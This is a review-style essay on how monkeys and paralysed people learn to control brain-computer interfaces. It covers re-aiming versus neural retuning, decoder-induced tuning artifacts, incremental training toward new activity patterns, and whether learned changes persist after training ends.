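Credit assignment is easier with four units than with 26, because each of the four is the only one that pushes the cursor in its direction. Each of 26 units with similar influence supplies about 4 percent of the cursor's movement. But retuning is harder to demonstrate with only four units, because the experimenter has no large group of unchanged decoder units to compare with the others. Liu and Schieber judged four units too few to test statistically for a common rotation.

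Armenta Salas and Helms Tillery (2016), in *Uniform and Non-uniform Perturbations in Brain-Machine Interface Task Elicit Similar Neural Strategies*, compared two kinds of decoder change in the same two monkeys. One rotated the whole output by 30 degrees. For the other, they took four to six pairs of units with highly correlated firing and turned the decoder direction of one unit in each pair by 90 degrees. Together, these turns did not rotate the output substantially, so the monkeys could not have corrected them simply by rotating their aim.

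The monkeys made larger errors after the change to selected pairs and needed more attempts to recover, but the changes in preferred direction and in the correlations between units followed similar trends in both tasks. Only the final tuning depended on the decoder. Armenta Salas and Helms Tillery suggest that the brain searches for a solution by changing the whole population, even when the experimenter has changed only a few units. If so, different final tuning would be weak evidence of a different learning process, because the same kind of search can end with different solutions.

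Ferrea and colleagues also rotated the whole output, so tuning alone can't distinguish re-aiming from uniform retuning in their neurons. But their monkeys had to remember the target for a while before moving the cursor, and during this delay, activity in both the frontal and parietal areas already matched the corrected command.

Retuning could explain this only if the tuning of neurons in several areas, including many neurons with no effect on the reward, had shifted in the same direction within 300 attempts. The areas did differ somewhat, with changes in planning activity carrying over into the corrected movement more strongly in the frontal areas than in the parietal cortex.

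### Tuning that the decoder creates

A neuron that moves a cursor will be correlated with the cursor whatever its firing means to the brain. Lebedev (2017), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, a commentary on an experiment in which monkeys used one decoder for weeks, shows how this can produce misleading tuning curves. Let a neuron's rate N affect the cursor's horizontal and vertical movement:

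x = aN + the contribution of the other neurons

y = bN + the contribution of the other neurons

If the neuron fires independently of the others, a plot of its firing against the cursor's movement will show a preferred direction equal to the direction of the vector (a, b), even if its firing is meaningless. When a neuron that pushes the cursor right fires a burst, the cursor moves further right, so the neuron looks tuned to rightward movement. If the experimenter then makes it push the cursor up, it will look tuned to upward movement. Someone who plotted firing against cursor movement could easily mistake this change for retuning.

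Neurons with large weights can also distort the apparent tuning of other neurons. Suppose neuron A pushes the cursor right with a weight of 1, neuron B pushes it up with a weight of 5, and their firing rates rise and fall together by equal amounts. Whenever A fires more, the cursor moves 1 unit right and 5 units up, so A's preferred direction appears to be about 79 degrees, although A itself pushes the cursor toward 0 degrees. Lebedev suggests this effect may explain why many neurons appear to have similar preferred directions during BCI control.

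The most important control is to plot firing against the target. The experimenter chooses the target at random, so a chance burst of firing can't affect it. Jarosiewicz, Chase, and Liu and Schieber all related firing to the target in some form. Chase and colleagues pooled many attempts to estimate one aim per target, so they could not mistake a chance burst that deflected the cursor on one attempt for a change of aim on that attempt.

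The problem can return if the analysis leaves out failures. If a neuron fires at random, the cursor will tend to reach the right-hand target on attempts when the "right" neuron happened to be active, and a plot of the successes alone will show tuning. Liu and Schieber analysed only successful attempts, but this excluded few failures, because their monkeys succeeded on about 95 and 86 percent of attempts in the sessions they used.

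Even without this bias, a monkey that controls a cursor with four neurons must fire them in a way that suits their assigned directions, at least on average. The shift of their preferred directions toward the assigned ones therefore shows mainly that the monkey learned the task, and either re-aiming or retuning could have caused it. Unrewarded neurons are more informative because the decoder gives them no weight, but they can also seem tuned to the cursor's movement if their firing is correlated with that of rewarded neurons.

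The decoder Lebedev discusses used ten successive 100-millisecond stretches of activity, each with its own weights, so a neuron could push the cursor in different directions depending on how recently it had fired. An analysis that averages over a single window can't capture this. He suggests either measuring the preferred direction for each stretch separately and comparing it with that stretch's weights, or using a simpler decoder with only one stretch. Jarosiewicz and Chase came close to the second option, since their decoders smoothed the activity over five short steps but gave each unit a single direction.

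### Hidden movements and changing recordings

A monkey with a restrained arm can still press against the restraint. Lebedev raises this possibility about the experiment he discusses, in which the researchers recorded muscle activity but did not report results that would rule out pressing in different directions for different targets. Pressing in a new direction would be a form of re-aiming. But it could also look like retuning if the monkey tensed its arm differently for each target, because posture and force affect some neurons more than others. Orsborn and Carmena note the related problem that an animal free to move may learn how its movements relate to the cursor without learning anything about the neurons themselves.

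Experimenters have tried to rule out movement as the source of cursor control. Chase and colleagues restrained both arms and saw no obvious fidgeting that matched the cursor's movement, but did not record muscle activity. Armenta Salas and Helms Tillery paused the task whenever a monkey lifted a hand from its pads, but the monkey could still have pressed down on them. Ferrea and colleagues left the hand free and tracked it. Its remaining movements were small, and their correlation with cursor speed was below 0.1 in both monkeys. This largely rules out visible hand movements as the source of control, but not muscle tension without movement or activity in other muscles.

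Changes in the recording can also look like retuning. A recorded unit sometimes contains several cells whose spikes experimenters cannot separate. If a rightward and an upward cell contribute equally to one unit, its preferred direction is 45 degrees. If the electrode shifts slightly and loses the rightward cell, the unit's preferred direction becomes 90 degrees, although both cells are still firing as before. Chase and colleagues mention such drift, fatigue and loss of thirst as possible reasons why modulation fell in all their units over a session.

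Drift is an unlikely explanation for the extra shift in the reassigned units. Jarosiewicz and colleagues picked those units at random, so drift should have affected both groups alike. The difference between the groups also disappeared when the experimenters restored the original decoder, and a displaced electrode is unlikely to have moved back at that moment.

Researchers are more likely to mistake one neuron for another when an experiment lasts for days, since one cell can replace another on the same electrode. Liu and Schieber avoided much of this problem by recording the joystick and BCI attempts within about two hours of each other. To avoid counting the same neuron twice, they also compared units from different days by spike shape, average firing rate, spike timing and correlations with other units. As a result, they excluded 103 of 531 recordings from one monkey and 212 of 823 from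 the other.

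## What longer practice and harder demands do to activity patterns

Most of the failures described so far occurred within an hour or two of practice. In the study by Sadtler and colleagues, monkeys rarely mastered decoders outside the intrinsic manifold in one session. With decoders inside it, monkeys reused their existing activity patterns. They might produce new patterns with a week of practice.

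### Small steps over many days

Emily Oby and colleagues tested this in 2019. According to their summary, quoted in MindBlog's *Re-skilling the brain* (2019), monkeys learned a new skill over several days by generating new patterns of neural activity. A patent application, *Method of Incremental Training to Create New Patterns of Physiological Control Signals* (2021), describes the procedure in detail. Two monkeys, L and N, moved a cursor to eight targets with about 90 motor cortex units. The experimenters made an outside-manifold decoder by shuffling the units, as Sadtler and colleagues had done, but led the monkeys to it through a series of mixtures:

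Dₐ = (1 − a/5) D_old + (a/5) D_new

Here the experimenters set a to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5 in turn before giving the monkey the full new decoder at a = 5. Monkey N moved to the next value when it succeeded in at least 80 percent of 40 attempts and was no longer getting faster. Monkey L gave up more easily, so the experimenters used their own judgement to decide when it should move on.

The three-neuron example shows how the steps could help. If the decoder changes from v = x₁ + x₃ to v = x₁ − x₃ all at once, the old patterns, in which neurons 1 and 3 fire together, no longer move the cursor, and the monkey has nothing to build on. At step 4 the mixture is v = x₁ − 0.6x₃, and the old pattern (6, −2, 6) still moves the cursor at 2.4. If neuron 3 happens to fire a little less, as in (6, −2, 5), the speed rises to 3. The monkey can now see an advantage in separating the two neurons. (The real decoders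 were less extreme, since the experimenters chose ones that let the cursor move a little from the start.)

*Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* gives a related explanation, based on a simulated network. When switched abruptly to an outside-manifold decoder, the network could not learn which corrections to send back to its neurons. Intermediate decoders that overlapped with its current activity could give it usable corrections at each step.

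The experimenters ran 15 multi-day experiments with gradual steps, lasting 7 to 16 days in monkey L and 6 to 11 in monkey N. The monkeys improved over days, with dips and rebounds. Going through the steps in a single day was not effective, and 11 experiments with several days of practice but no steps gave inconsistent results. This suggests the monkeys needed both time and small steps. But the experiments without steps lasted only 3 to 7 days, so the multi-day experiments with steps may have gone better partly because the monkeys practised for longer.

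### Detecting a new pattern

A monkey that controls a difficult decoder may only be making better use of old patterns. To find out, the experimenters passed every pattern from before training through the new decoder and drew an outline, which they called the "speed limit", around 95 percent of the resulting cursor velocities. If the old patterns could move the cursor right at no more than 18, a later speed of 25 must have come from a new pattern. The test is conservative because it misses new patterns that produce slow movements.

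Over the days of training, a growing share of patterns fell outside the outline that contained 95 percent of the old ones, and these patterns moved further from it. If the monkeys had only been repeating the 5 percent of old patterns already outside the outline, that distance should not have grown. The further the patterns moved, the more the cursor's progress toward the targets improved (a correlation of 0.40). This correlation accounts for about 16 percent of the variation in improvement, so the monkeys probably also gained by using old patterns better.

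Some of the new patterns were inside the manifold and others were outside it. In the three-neuron example, (6, −2, 2) would be outside, because it breaks the link between neurons 1 and 3. The experimenters split each pattern into a part inside the manifold and a part outside it, which in this example are (4, −2, 4) and (2, 0, −2). With the step 4 decoder, the inside part contributes 1.6 to the speed and the outside part contributes 3.2. In the monkeys, both kinds of change helped, and for many targets the outside part contributed more and more.

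The causal claim is unusually secure in a BCI, because the decoder's formula gives the exact effect of each pattern on the cursor. Whether the patterns were new to the monkeys is less certain, because the experimenters again measured the old repertoire during only one easy cursor task. The monkeys may also have discovered additional commands, as the re-aiming theorists suggest, without changing how each neuron responds to them.

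### Weeks with one decoder

Activity can reorganize even when the experimenter hasn't designed a decoder outside the manifold. In *Selective modulation of cortical population dynamics during neuroprosthetic skill learning*, Zippi, You and colleagues (2022) analysed recordings of two monkeys that practised with a fixed decoder over many days. The decoder used arbitrarily chosen neurons, 15 in one monkey and 10 in the other. The analysis covered 2,250 attempts per monkey, divided into 15 blocks.

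Firing became more variable from early to late training in both rewarded and unrewarded neurons, which suggests that the monkeys were exploring with a large part of the network. Zippi and colleagues then calculated how much of this variation the neurons shared:

shared fraction = shared variance / (shared variance + private variance)

If the shared variance rises from 4 to 6 while the private variance stays at 6, the shared fraction of the total variance rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The measured fraction rose in both monkeys, and the rewarded neurons accounted for most of the increase, though the evidence for their special role was statistically significant in only one monkey. Athalye and colleagues found a similar increase in shared variance when they rewarded mice with dopamine.

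In the monkey with enough suitable recordings, unrewarded neurons on the same electrodes as rewarded ones also became more coordinated, while those on other electrodes became less so. Neighbouring neurons may share some inputs, and the brain may reinforce small groups rather than single cells. Imperfect sorting of spikes on a shared electrode could also make neighbours look more alike.

To see whether the combinations themselves changed, Zippi and colleagues compared the space of shared activity in each block with that in the first. A score of 1 means the two spaces coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles. The score fell over training in both groups of neurons, more steeply in the rewarded group. Blocks that differed more from the first also had higher success rates. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two measures that change steadily with practice will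 be correlated.

In the first block, the monkeys were struggling with an unfamiliar decoder, so activity that later moved away from that starting point had not necessarily left the natural repertoire. The monkeys may have tried many familiar intentions at first and later settled on a few. A change of aim alone less easily explains why the rewarded neurons changed more than the others, unless the two groups had different tuning.

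### Seconds, minutes and days

Weeks of training also give slower biological processes time to act. In *Metaplasticity and continual learning*, Chueh, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose that three processes occur one after another when mice learn to use a BCI.

The first, behavioural time scale plasticity, works over seconds. A long electrical event in a dendrite strengthens inputs that were active around the same time, even if they did not help the neuron fire. In the hippocampus, one to about five repetitions can be enough. The second, intrinsic plasticity, develops over minutes and changes how readily the neuron fires in response to its inputs. The third, synaptic scaling, takes hours to days. If a neuron has become too active, it weakens all its inputs until its firing returns to a stable level.

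These processes would affect tuning differently. Suppose the upward cell, which fires at 20 + 10 cos(d − 90°), has a rate proportional to its total input. The first process might add an input of 5 + 5 cos(d − 180°), which is strongest for leftward movement. This raises the baseline to 25 and turns the preferred direction from 90 to about 117 degrees. Synaptic scaling then reduces every input by a fifth, which returns the baseline to 20 but leaves the preferred direction at about 117 degrees. An experimenter who checked only the average firing rate after training would miss the change in tuning.

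To test the fast processes, Chueh and colleagues used light to hold individual neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice at a chosen level of activity, and compared the neurons' responses to brief test pulses before and after. Substantial changes of the first kind appeared within seconds, followed by changes in excitability over minutes. The researchers also trained mice to raise the activity of two neurons above that of two others to earn water, and repeated the training with different groups of neurons over days and weeks. The fast changes could predict how well the mice controlled the BCI over that time.

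This adds to the case that connections can change quickly enough to help in a first session. It is weaker evidence for the slow process, which Chueh and colleagues say only "might" stabilize what the mice have learned. A neuron that a laser keeps active may also change more than one that a mouse activates for water. And the task was easy compared with those that used outside-manifold decoders. Daie and colleagues found that mice can learn to drive a single neuron in about seven minutes, and when the reward depends on the difference between two pairs of cells, many familiar patterns would probably earn it.

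The model is also meant to explain representational drift, a gradual change in the neural activity that accompanies a behaviour while the behaviour itself stays the same. Drift occurs even without a BCI, so in a study lasting weeks, some of the change in a rewarded neuron would have happened anyway. Measuring how much requires a comparison with unrewarded neurons or untrained animals.

### Playing a sequence backwards

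A decoder that reads one moment of activity at a time does not directly constrain the order in which patterns occur. Oby later studied this order with Aaron Batista, Byron Yu and others in "Dynamical constraints on neural population activity" (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025). Models of neural dynamics assume that the brain's activity follows fixed sequences, and the researchers wanted experimental evidence, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural population activity is a one way highway*.

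Researchers challenged monkeys to break the sequences of neural activity that occur naturally in the motor cortex, including by producing one in reverse. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the monkeys could not do this, even with visual feedback showing them how and a reward for succeeding.

A small example shows why reversal is hard even when every pattern is familiar. Describe the activity with two factors, and suppose that the network's connections turn it by a quarter circle at each step:

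(1, 0) → (0, 1) → (−1, 0) → (0, −1)

The reversed sequence contains the same four patterns. But from (0, 1) the network moves to (−1, 0) on its own, and the monkey now needs it to reach (1, 0). Input from outside the network would have to add (2, 0), which is twice the size of the activity, and make a similar correction at every step.

Sadtler and colleagues found a limit on which patterns a monkey could produce, whereas this limit is on the order in which it can produce them. A monkey may be able to produce every pattern a decoder requires and still fail because it cannot produce them in the required order. The result supports the account in which monkeys learn quickly by choosing a new starting state and letting the network run from there. It also means that rewarding one pattern in the middle of a sequence may make the patterns before and after it more frequent, even if the experimenter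 did not intend this.

The researchers attribute the monkeys' failure to the circuit's wiring. In the example, though, a strong enough input could reverse the sequence without changing the wiring, so the monkeys may have failed because upstream areas could not provide it. The re-aiming theorists pointed out the same ambiguity about the manifold.

It is also unknown how permanent the limit is. In a commentary on the work, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) writes that the patterns of activity over time "cannot change rapidly" and compares the limit to the plateau a tennis player reaches after hours of practice. The outside-manifold decoders also looked nearly impossible to learn until monkeys had a week or more of gradual training.

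### Rewarding a rhythm

Some timing demands are much easier to meet. In *Inducing gamma oscillations and precise spike synchrony by operant conditioning via brain-machine interface* (2013), Engelhard and colleagues rewarded monkeys for strengthening a rhythm of about 30 to 50 cycles per second at chosen sites in the motor cortex. The monkeys moved a cursor by changing the strength of the rhythm. They learned to produce the rhythm, and the neurons' spikes became much more synchronized.

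The reward depended on the rhythm and not on the spikes, but the two are hard to separate. The voltage around an electrode is the sum of small contributions from many cells. If 100 cells each contribute a wave of height 1 and all the waves peak together, the total has a height of 100. If the timing is random, the waves mostly cancel and the total is typically about 10. Synchronizing the cells can therefore greatly strengthen the rhythm without making any cell more active, which largely explains why synchrony increased along with the rhythm.

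The motor cortex produces rhythms like this even without training, so the monkeys may have learned to enter a familiar state more often and stay in it longer. If so, this task is quite different from reversing a sequence, although both involve timing.

*Volitional Generation of Reproducible, Efficient Temporal Patterns* describes another task that rewarded the timing of activity, and examines whether success came with a general rise in firing. Late in learning, the unrewarded neurons that changed significantly either mostly fired less or were evenly split between increases and decreases, so a general rise in firing doesn't explain how the subjects met the demand.

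### A target that stays still

A decoder can only train new activity patterns if success keeps requiring activity the subject doesn't yet produce. Many BCIs instead adjust the decoder to fit the user. Suppose a person's brain activity scores 2 at rest and 4 when the person tries to move, and the classifier counts a score above 6 as an attempt. The person has to change their brain activity to succeed. If the experimenter refits the classifier and the boundary moves to 3, the person can succeed without changing it.

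*De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* (Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba, 2022) compared these arrangements in 21 adults wearing EEG caps. Each person used one of three classifiers for 16 blocks of 20 trials, alternately resting and trying to move something on a screen.

The first classifier was fixed and used the rhythm over the left motor cortex, which normally weakens when someone imagines moving the right hand. It measured the weakening as

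E = −10 log₁₀(P / P_rest)

where P is the current power of the rhythm at 8 to 13 cycles per second and P_rest is its power at rest. If the power halves, E is about 3, and the virtual hand opened fully at 10, when the power had fallen to a tenth.

The second classifier was also fixed but used signals from a site at the top of the head, and the participants had to work out how to move a virtual tail. The classifier required the rhythm at that site to weaken, but the obvious strategies, trying to move the feet or turning attention inward, tend to strengthen it. The third classifier used signals from the whole head, and the experimenters refitted it after every block.

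Iwama and colleagues reduced 645 measures of brain activity to a map in which similar states lie close together. With the first classifier, the map stretched along the feature the classifier used. With the tail, the map changed shape so that rest and effort differed in the direction the classifier required. The refitted classifier produced neither change.

This fits the idea that a fixed demand reshapes activity and a changing one doesn't, but the refitted classifier also differed from the others by using signals from the whole head. Only about seven people used each classifier. The map kept only about 20 percent of the variance in the features that the fixed classifiers rewarded, and its shape isn't comparable to the intrinsic manifold of a population of neurons. The experiment took place within two hours, so the changes may have been new mental strategies rather than new capacities.

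Refitting the decoder doesn't always prevent learning. Physics World describes a participant whose decoder kept adapting but started each day from the previous day's weights. He improved over many days, and when the researchers reset the decoder after several weeks, he quickly returned to the same patterns of activity. When they had started the decoder afresh every day, he had sometimes needed hours to gain control, and on some days never did. Learning may depend on whether the decoder stays similar enough from day to day for the person to build on what worked before.

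Longer practice seems to change activity patterns little when the task doesn't require them to change. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* followed a paralysed woman who used a BCI that recognized which finger she was trying to move. The patterns for her fingers changed very little over weeks. She knew which fingers the decoder tended to confuse, yet their patterns did not become more distinct. The experimenters had not altered the decoder to make her change her patterns, and she learned which finger it had chosen only after each attempt, so she had little guidance on how to do better.

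### Pressure, time and the size of the change

These results suggest that subjects will probably use familiar patterns, however long training lasts, if those patterns earn the full reward. If familiar patterns earn only part of the reward, activity is likely to move out of its usual range when the readout stays fixed or changes slowly, each step brings a visible gain, and training lasts for days. When the task requires a large change all at once, subjects tend to fail rather than produce new activity.

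The prediction rests on few subjects, and some of the most useful comparisons are missing. Gradual steps should be tested against an equal number of days without them. Nobody knows whether a monkey could learn to reverse a sequence with weeks of training, perhaps starting with slight departures from the natural order. The EEG comparison should test a fixed classifier against a refitted one, with both using the same electrodes over many days.

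Leaving the usual range is also a property of the population's activity, and it doesn't show what happens to any one neuron's tuning. To find out, an experimenter would have to measure the same neurons' tuning during ordinary reaches before and after the weeks of training.

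## Whether ordinary tuning returns when the reward stops

A monkey that controls a cursor for two hours a day uses the same motor cortex to reach, climb and eat the rest of the time. If it learned to control the cursor by re-aiming, the upward cell should still prefer upward movement during these ordinary activities. If learning changed the cell's inputs instead, its preferred direction may also have changed during ordinary reaching, unless the changed inputs are active only when the monkey uses the BCI.

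To test whether ordinary tuning returns, an experimenter can measure a cell's tuning during ordinary reaches, then during BCI control, then during ordinary reaches again. If the preferred direction goes from 90 degrees to 120 and back to 90, the change was temporary. If it ends at 105, half of the shift has outlasted the task. The experimenter must be sure that the recordings come from the same cell and know how much the estimate varies by chance. If repeated measurements vary by 10 degrees, a lasting shift of 5 degrees in that cell will go unnoticed.

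Fetz and Finocchio's biceps cell kept its link with elbow bending after training. This was an early hint that ordinary tuning survives conditioning, but it came from one cell in one long session.

### Nineteen days with one decoder

Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, followed the same units for much longer. Two monkeys, P and R, first moved a cursor to eight targets with the right arm in a robotic frame. The experimenters fitted a linear decoder that estimated shoulder and elbow angles from the firing of 15 units in monkey P and 10 in monkey R. They then took the arm out of the frame, restrained it, and used the decoder's output to move the cursor. They kept the decoder fixed for up to 19 days in monkey P.

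The cursor wandered at first, but monkey P's performance levelled off after day 8, and by then it could control the cursor well from the first minutes of each session. The tuning of its units during BCI control settled at about the same time. From day 9 to day 19, 14 of the 15 units had no significant change in preferred direction. Ganguly and Carmena call the stable set of tuning curves a "prosthetic motor map".

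The monkey was using the whole group of units, not just a few good ones. When the experimenters removed three units at random from the decoder, accuracy fell by more than half, and the average time to reach a target on successful trials rose from 2.5 to 5.3 seconds.

Seven of the 15 units in monkey P and 5 of the 10 in monkey R also became more strongly tuned in the BCI task and stayed that way. The monkeys kept making ordinary reaches in daily sessions, and the units' tuning in those sessions stayed stable. If the increases had carried over into reaching, the tuning curves for the arm should have become steeper. These results are the best evidence that a neuron can acquire a new, lasting pattern of tuning in a BCI task without losing its old one in ordinary movement. Supporters of re-aiming cite stable arm tuning as evidence that learning leaves motor cortex circuits largely intact.

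The evidence has a weakness, though, because Ganguly and Carmena used the reaches mainly to check their recordings. They could record 75 to 100 clear units a day, but only a small set stayed recognizable for weeks. They picked these by spike shape and timing, and counted stable tuning during reaching as a further sign that an electrode was still recording the same cell. If a unit preferred upward reaches before training and leftward reaches afterwards, an experimenter could reasonably conclude that the electrode had moved to another cell and leave the unit out, even if the same cell had changed its tuning. Any selection of this kind would make arm tuning look more stable than it was. The bias may be small, since spike shape and timing were the main criteria, but a study designed to test arm tuning would choose its units without looking at their tuning.

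### A second decoder for the same neurons

Once monkey P had mastered its decoder, the experimenters fitted a new one to a fresh set of arm movements. The new decoder predicted the arm movements about as well as the old one, but 7 of the 15 weights for the shoulder and 4 of the 15 for the elbow had changed significantly. These differences were enough to spoil the monkey's control, which recovered when the experimenters restored the old decoder.

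The monkey then practised with both decoders every day, using different coloured targets for each. By the fourth day it got 97.5 percent of attempts right with one and 99 percent with the other. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Sedwick, 2009), a summary for general readers, reports that the monkey could switch easily between the two when the colours showed which decoder was in use.

Nine of the 15 units had significantly different tuning under the two decoders. The overall tuning pattern under the old decoder still closely matched its earlier pattern (average correlation 0.86), while the pattern under the new decoder correlated at only 0.3 with the earlier ones. The same cell could therefore have one preferred direction when the monkey reached, another with the old decoder and a third with the new one, all within a day.

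This makes it hard to conclude from a change in tuning during BCI control that a cell has lost its function. A cell's tuning depends on the task, and the monkey seems able to keep several tasks separate. But the result doesn't show how. The monkey may have adjusted its aim separately for each target with each decoder. Or the coloured targets may have evoked different inputs to the motor cortex, some of which had become stronger through practice.

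The size of the shifts also depends on how one measures them. With the new decoder, one unit had a preferred direction of 29 degrees when Ganguly and Carmena plotted its firing against the target, and 96 degrees when they plotted it against the cursor's path in the first 200 milliseconds. For another unit the figures were 352 and 74 degrees. The choice of plot changed these preferred directions by 67 and 82 degrees, more than many of the shifts that experimenters attribute to learning. Tuning differed significantly between the two decoders on either measure, although Lebedev has shown that plotting firing against the cursor can produce tuning that comes only from the decoder's weights.

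In another experiment, the monkey learned to use a decoder whose weights the experimenters had shuffled among 41 units, so that it no longer predicted arm movements. From the third day to the eighth, the monkey succeeded on 94 percent of attempts, and the tuning again settled. When the experimenters refitted the decoder every day, performance was more variable and the tuning did not settle during the experiment. Lasting tuning patterns therefore seem to depend more on keeping the decoder fixed than on whether it matches natural arm movements.

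### Neurons that the decoder ignored

The 2009 study mostly concerned units that fed the decoder. *Reversible large-scale modification of cortical networks during neuroprosthetic control* (Ganguly et al., 2011) compared such units with motor cortex neurons that the decoder did not use. Preferred directions changed in both groups when the monkeys used the BCI. As the monkeys learned, the modulation of the neurons outside the decoder fell relative to that of the neurons feeding it. The changes were markedly stable from day to day and "readily coexisted" with the network for controlling the arm.

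According to a reader's notes on the study from 2015, the neurons in neither group rotated together substantially. The difference in modulation appeared only once the monkeys were proficient. The experimenters recorded arm control, then BCI control, then arm control again. Modulation depth differed during the BCI session but was similar in the two arm sessions. The word "reversible" in the title refers to this return.

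Tuning returned so quickly that the changes look more like a switch between two states of the same network than a weakening of cells' inputs. If BCI learning had weakened a cell's inputs, the cell should have stayed weakly tuned, at least for a while, when the monkey went back to reaching. The network could still have learned something lasting, such as which state to enter when the BCI task begins. The study gives weaker evidence about small lasting changes, because the experimenters again used tuning during arm movements to help confirm that their recordings were stable.

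Bridges, Stickle and Moxon (2024), in *Transitioning from global to local computational strategies during brain-machine interface learning*, found a similar progression. Animals that learned the task changed the firing of neurons both inside and outside the decoder at first, but later changed only those inside it. If unrewarded neurons drift back toward their usual activity while the reward is still available, there may be little change left to reverse once it stops. A study that ends after one session could therefore find widespread changes that would have faded with practice.

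Some of the shifts on entering the BCI task may not reflect learning. *Shifts in Estimated Preferred Directions During Simulated BMI Experiments With No Adaptation* (2021) simulated a brain that estimates where the cursor is and corrects its course, then switched it from arm control to a BCI. The estimated preferred directions could shift even though the simulated neurons did not adapt. Roughly, this is because a cursor driven by noisy recordings goes off course in ways that an arm doesn't, so the brain sends different corrections. Plotting firing against the target mixes these corrections in with the planned movement. When the monkey goes back to using its arm, the corrections return to normal and so do the estimates. A shift that appears with the BCI and disappears without it may therefore reflect learning, but it could also occur without any.

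### The same cursor movement from different firing

Not every experiment has found that activity returns to its old form. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024), in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, analysed 43 sessions with three monkeys, J, N and L, from the experiments in which Sadtler and colleagues introduced the intrinsic manifold. In each session, the monkey controlled a cursor with a familiar decoder, learned a new one inside the manifold over several hundred attempts, and then went back to the familiar one. Its performance with the familiar decoder recovered after the brief aftereffect that Sadtler and colleagues had described.

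When the monkey returned to the familiar task, its neurons did not fire as they had in the first part of the session. For many targets, the average activity of the population had shifted, and the tuning of single units had changed too. This suggests that the monkey had not simply gone back to its old way of doing the task.

This is possible because a decoder has far fewer outputs than inputs. Take two neurons, with firing rates x₁ and x₂ measured from their averages, and two decoders for the speed of a cursor:

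familiar: v = x₁ + x₂

new: w = x₁ − x₂

To move the cursor right at a speed of 10 with the familiar decoder, the monkey can fire the neurons at (5, 5), (8, 2) or any other pair that adds up to 10. Suppose it starts with (5, 5). Under the new decoder this pattern gives a speed of 0, so the monkey has to learn another, such as (7, −3), which gives 10. When the familiar decoder returns, (7, −3) moves the cursor at only 4. The monkey could go back to (5, 5), but it could also settle on (8, 2). The cursor would then move at 10, as before, but neuron 1 would fire 3 more spikes per second for this target than it did originally, and neuron 2 would fire 3 fewer. If the monkey uses the opposite pattern for the opposite target, the modulation of neuron 1 along this axis has risen from 5 to 8, and that of neuron 2 has fallen from 5 to 2.

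The change from (5, 5) to (8, 2) is "output-null" for the familiar decoder, meaning it has no effect on the readout. With the new decoder, the same change raises the speed from 0 to 6. The monkey gains nothing from this while using the familiar decoder, but it would have a head start if the new decoder came back.

In the real experiment, ten factors determined two cursor velocities, so activity could change in eight dimensions without affecting the cursor. To test whether firing during the familiar task had become better suited to the new decoder, Losey and colleagues passed it through that decoder, which was not controlling the cursor at the time, and calculated how fast the cursor would have moved toward the target. They called the increase in this speed from the first part of the session to the third the "memory trace". It is 6 for the pair of decoders above. In the experiment, it was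 about 14.5 millimetres per second for one target they describe in detail.

The trace was positive for 218 of 344 targets (63 percent) and tended to be larger where the monkey had learned more. For those 218 targets, it lay mainly in the output-null dimensions of the familiar decoder, and the contribution of the other dimensions did not differ significantly from zero. The trace lasted to the end of the sessions in which the monkeys kept using the familiar decoder longest. In monkey L, which had learned least, the trace did not differ significantly from zero, so the positive result comes from monkeys J and N.

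The evidence suggests that the trace was not a compromise between the two decoders, left because the monkeys had not fully readjusted. The monkeys did take longer than at the start to reach 296 of the 344 targets, which Losey and colleagues put down to tiredness and satiation. But the trace was larger for the 48 targets that they reached faster than before. The activity also didn't retrace its earlier path in reverse, as it should have if the monkeys were only unlearning the new decoder.

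Unstable recordings seem unlikely to explain the trace, because it was positive on average across all eight targets of a session. If the electrodes had shifted, the activity would probably have moved in the same direction for all targets. Because the decoder is linear, a shift that helped with the target on the right would then have hurt with the target on the left, and the two effects would have tended to cancel.

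None of this shows that the neurons' relation to the monkey's intentions had changed. The trace is a difference in activity for the same target, and a monkey that has just spent an hour aiming in unusual ways may keep part of the habit when it doesn't hurt performance. Re-aiming with more than two command variables could easily leave such a trace.

### Why the two results differ

Neurons in Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys returned to their stable tuning during reaching, but activity in Losey and colleagues' monkeys did not return to its old pattern with the familiar decoder. Differences in method could explain much of this. Ganguly and Carmena compared tuning curves one unit at a time, with about a dozen units. Losey and colleagues used about 90 units and measured activity along the direction that mattered for the new decoder. Many small changes, each too weak to alter one cell's curve significantly,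 can add up along such a direction. Jarosiewicz and colleagues also found that the extra shift in the reassigned units disappeared when the original decoder returned, but their comparison would have missed a trace spread over the whole population.

Some of the tasks were also more alike than others. Reaching involves moving and feeling the arm, so a monkey has many cues that it isn't using the BCI. Losey and colleagues' monkeys, by contrast, used two decoders to move the same cursor to the same targets, with the arm still throughout, and switched decoders within hours. One would expect more to carry over between such similar tasks.

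Experiments, some of them on real arm movements, have had mixed results. Losey and colleagues cite several in which activity returned to its earlier form, including one that combined reaching with a BCI and one with a BCI in the visual cortex. They also cite Sun and colleagues, whose monkeys learned to reach while a force pushed the hand off course. Activity before each reach shifted during learning, and the shift remained after the force was removed. *Neural signatures of motor memories emerge in neural network models* reports that both this shift and the memory trace emerge in simulated networks that learn one task after another, which suggests that they may be ordinary by-products of sequential learning.

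Many patterns of activity in the motor cortex can produce the same muscle activity, so a monkey that reaches as smoothly as ever after weeks of BCI training may be doing so with slightly different firing. Unimpaired movement therefore doesn't prove that tuning is unchanged.

### Fingers that a woman could no longer move

A paralysed person can't make ordinary reaches between sessions, but can try to move as they did before the injury. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* followed a woman using a BCI that identified which finger she was trying to move, and recorded an average of 96 neurons per session in her posterior parietal cortex over ten sessions. The BCI identified the correct finger in 86 percent of attempts, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. In 70 percent of the errors, it confused the ring finger with the middle or little finger.

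Practice did not move the patterns for the confused fingers apart. The distances between all the finger patterns stayed very similar across sessions, with an average correlation of 0.90. They also resembled distances measured with fMRI in people who can move their fingers, so the arrangement seems to have persisted through years of paralysis and weeks of BCI use.

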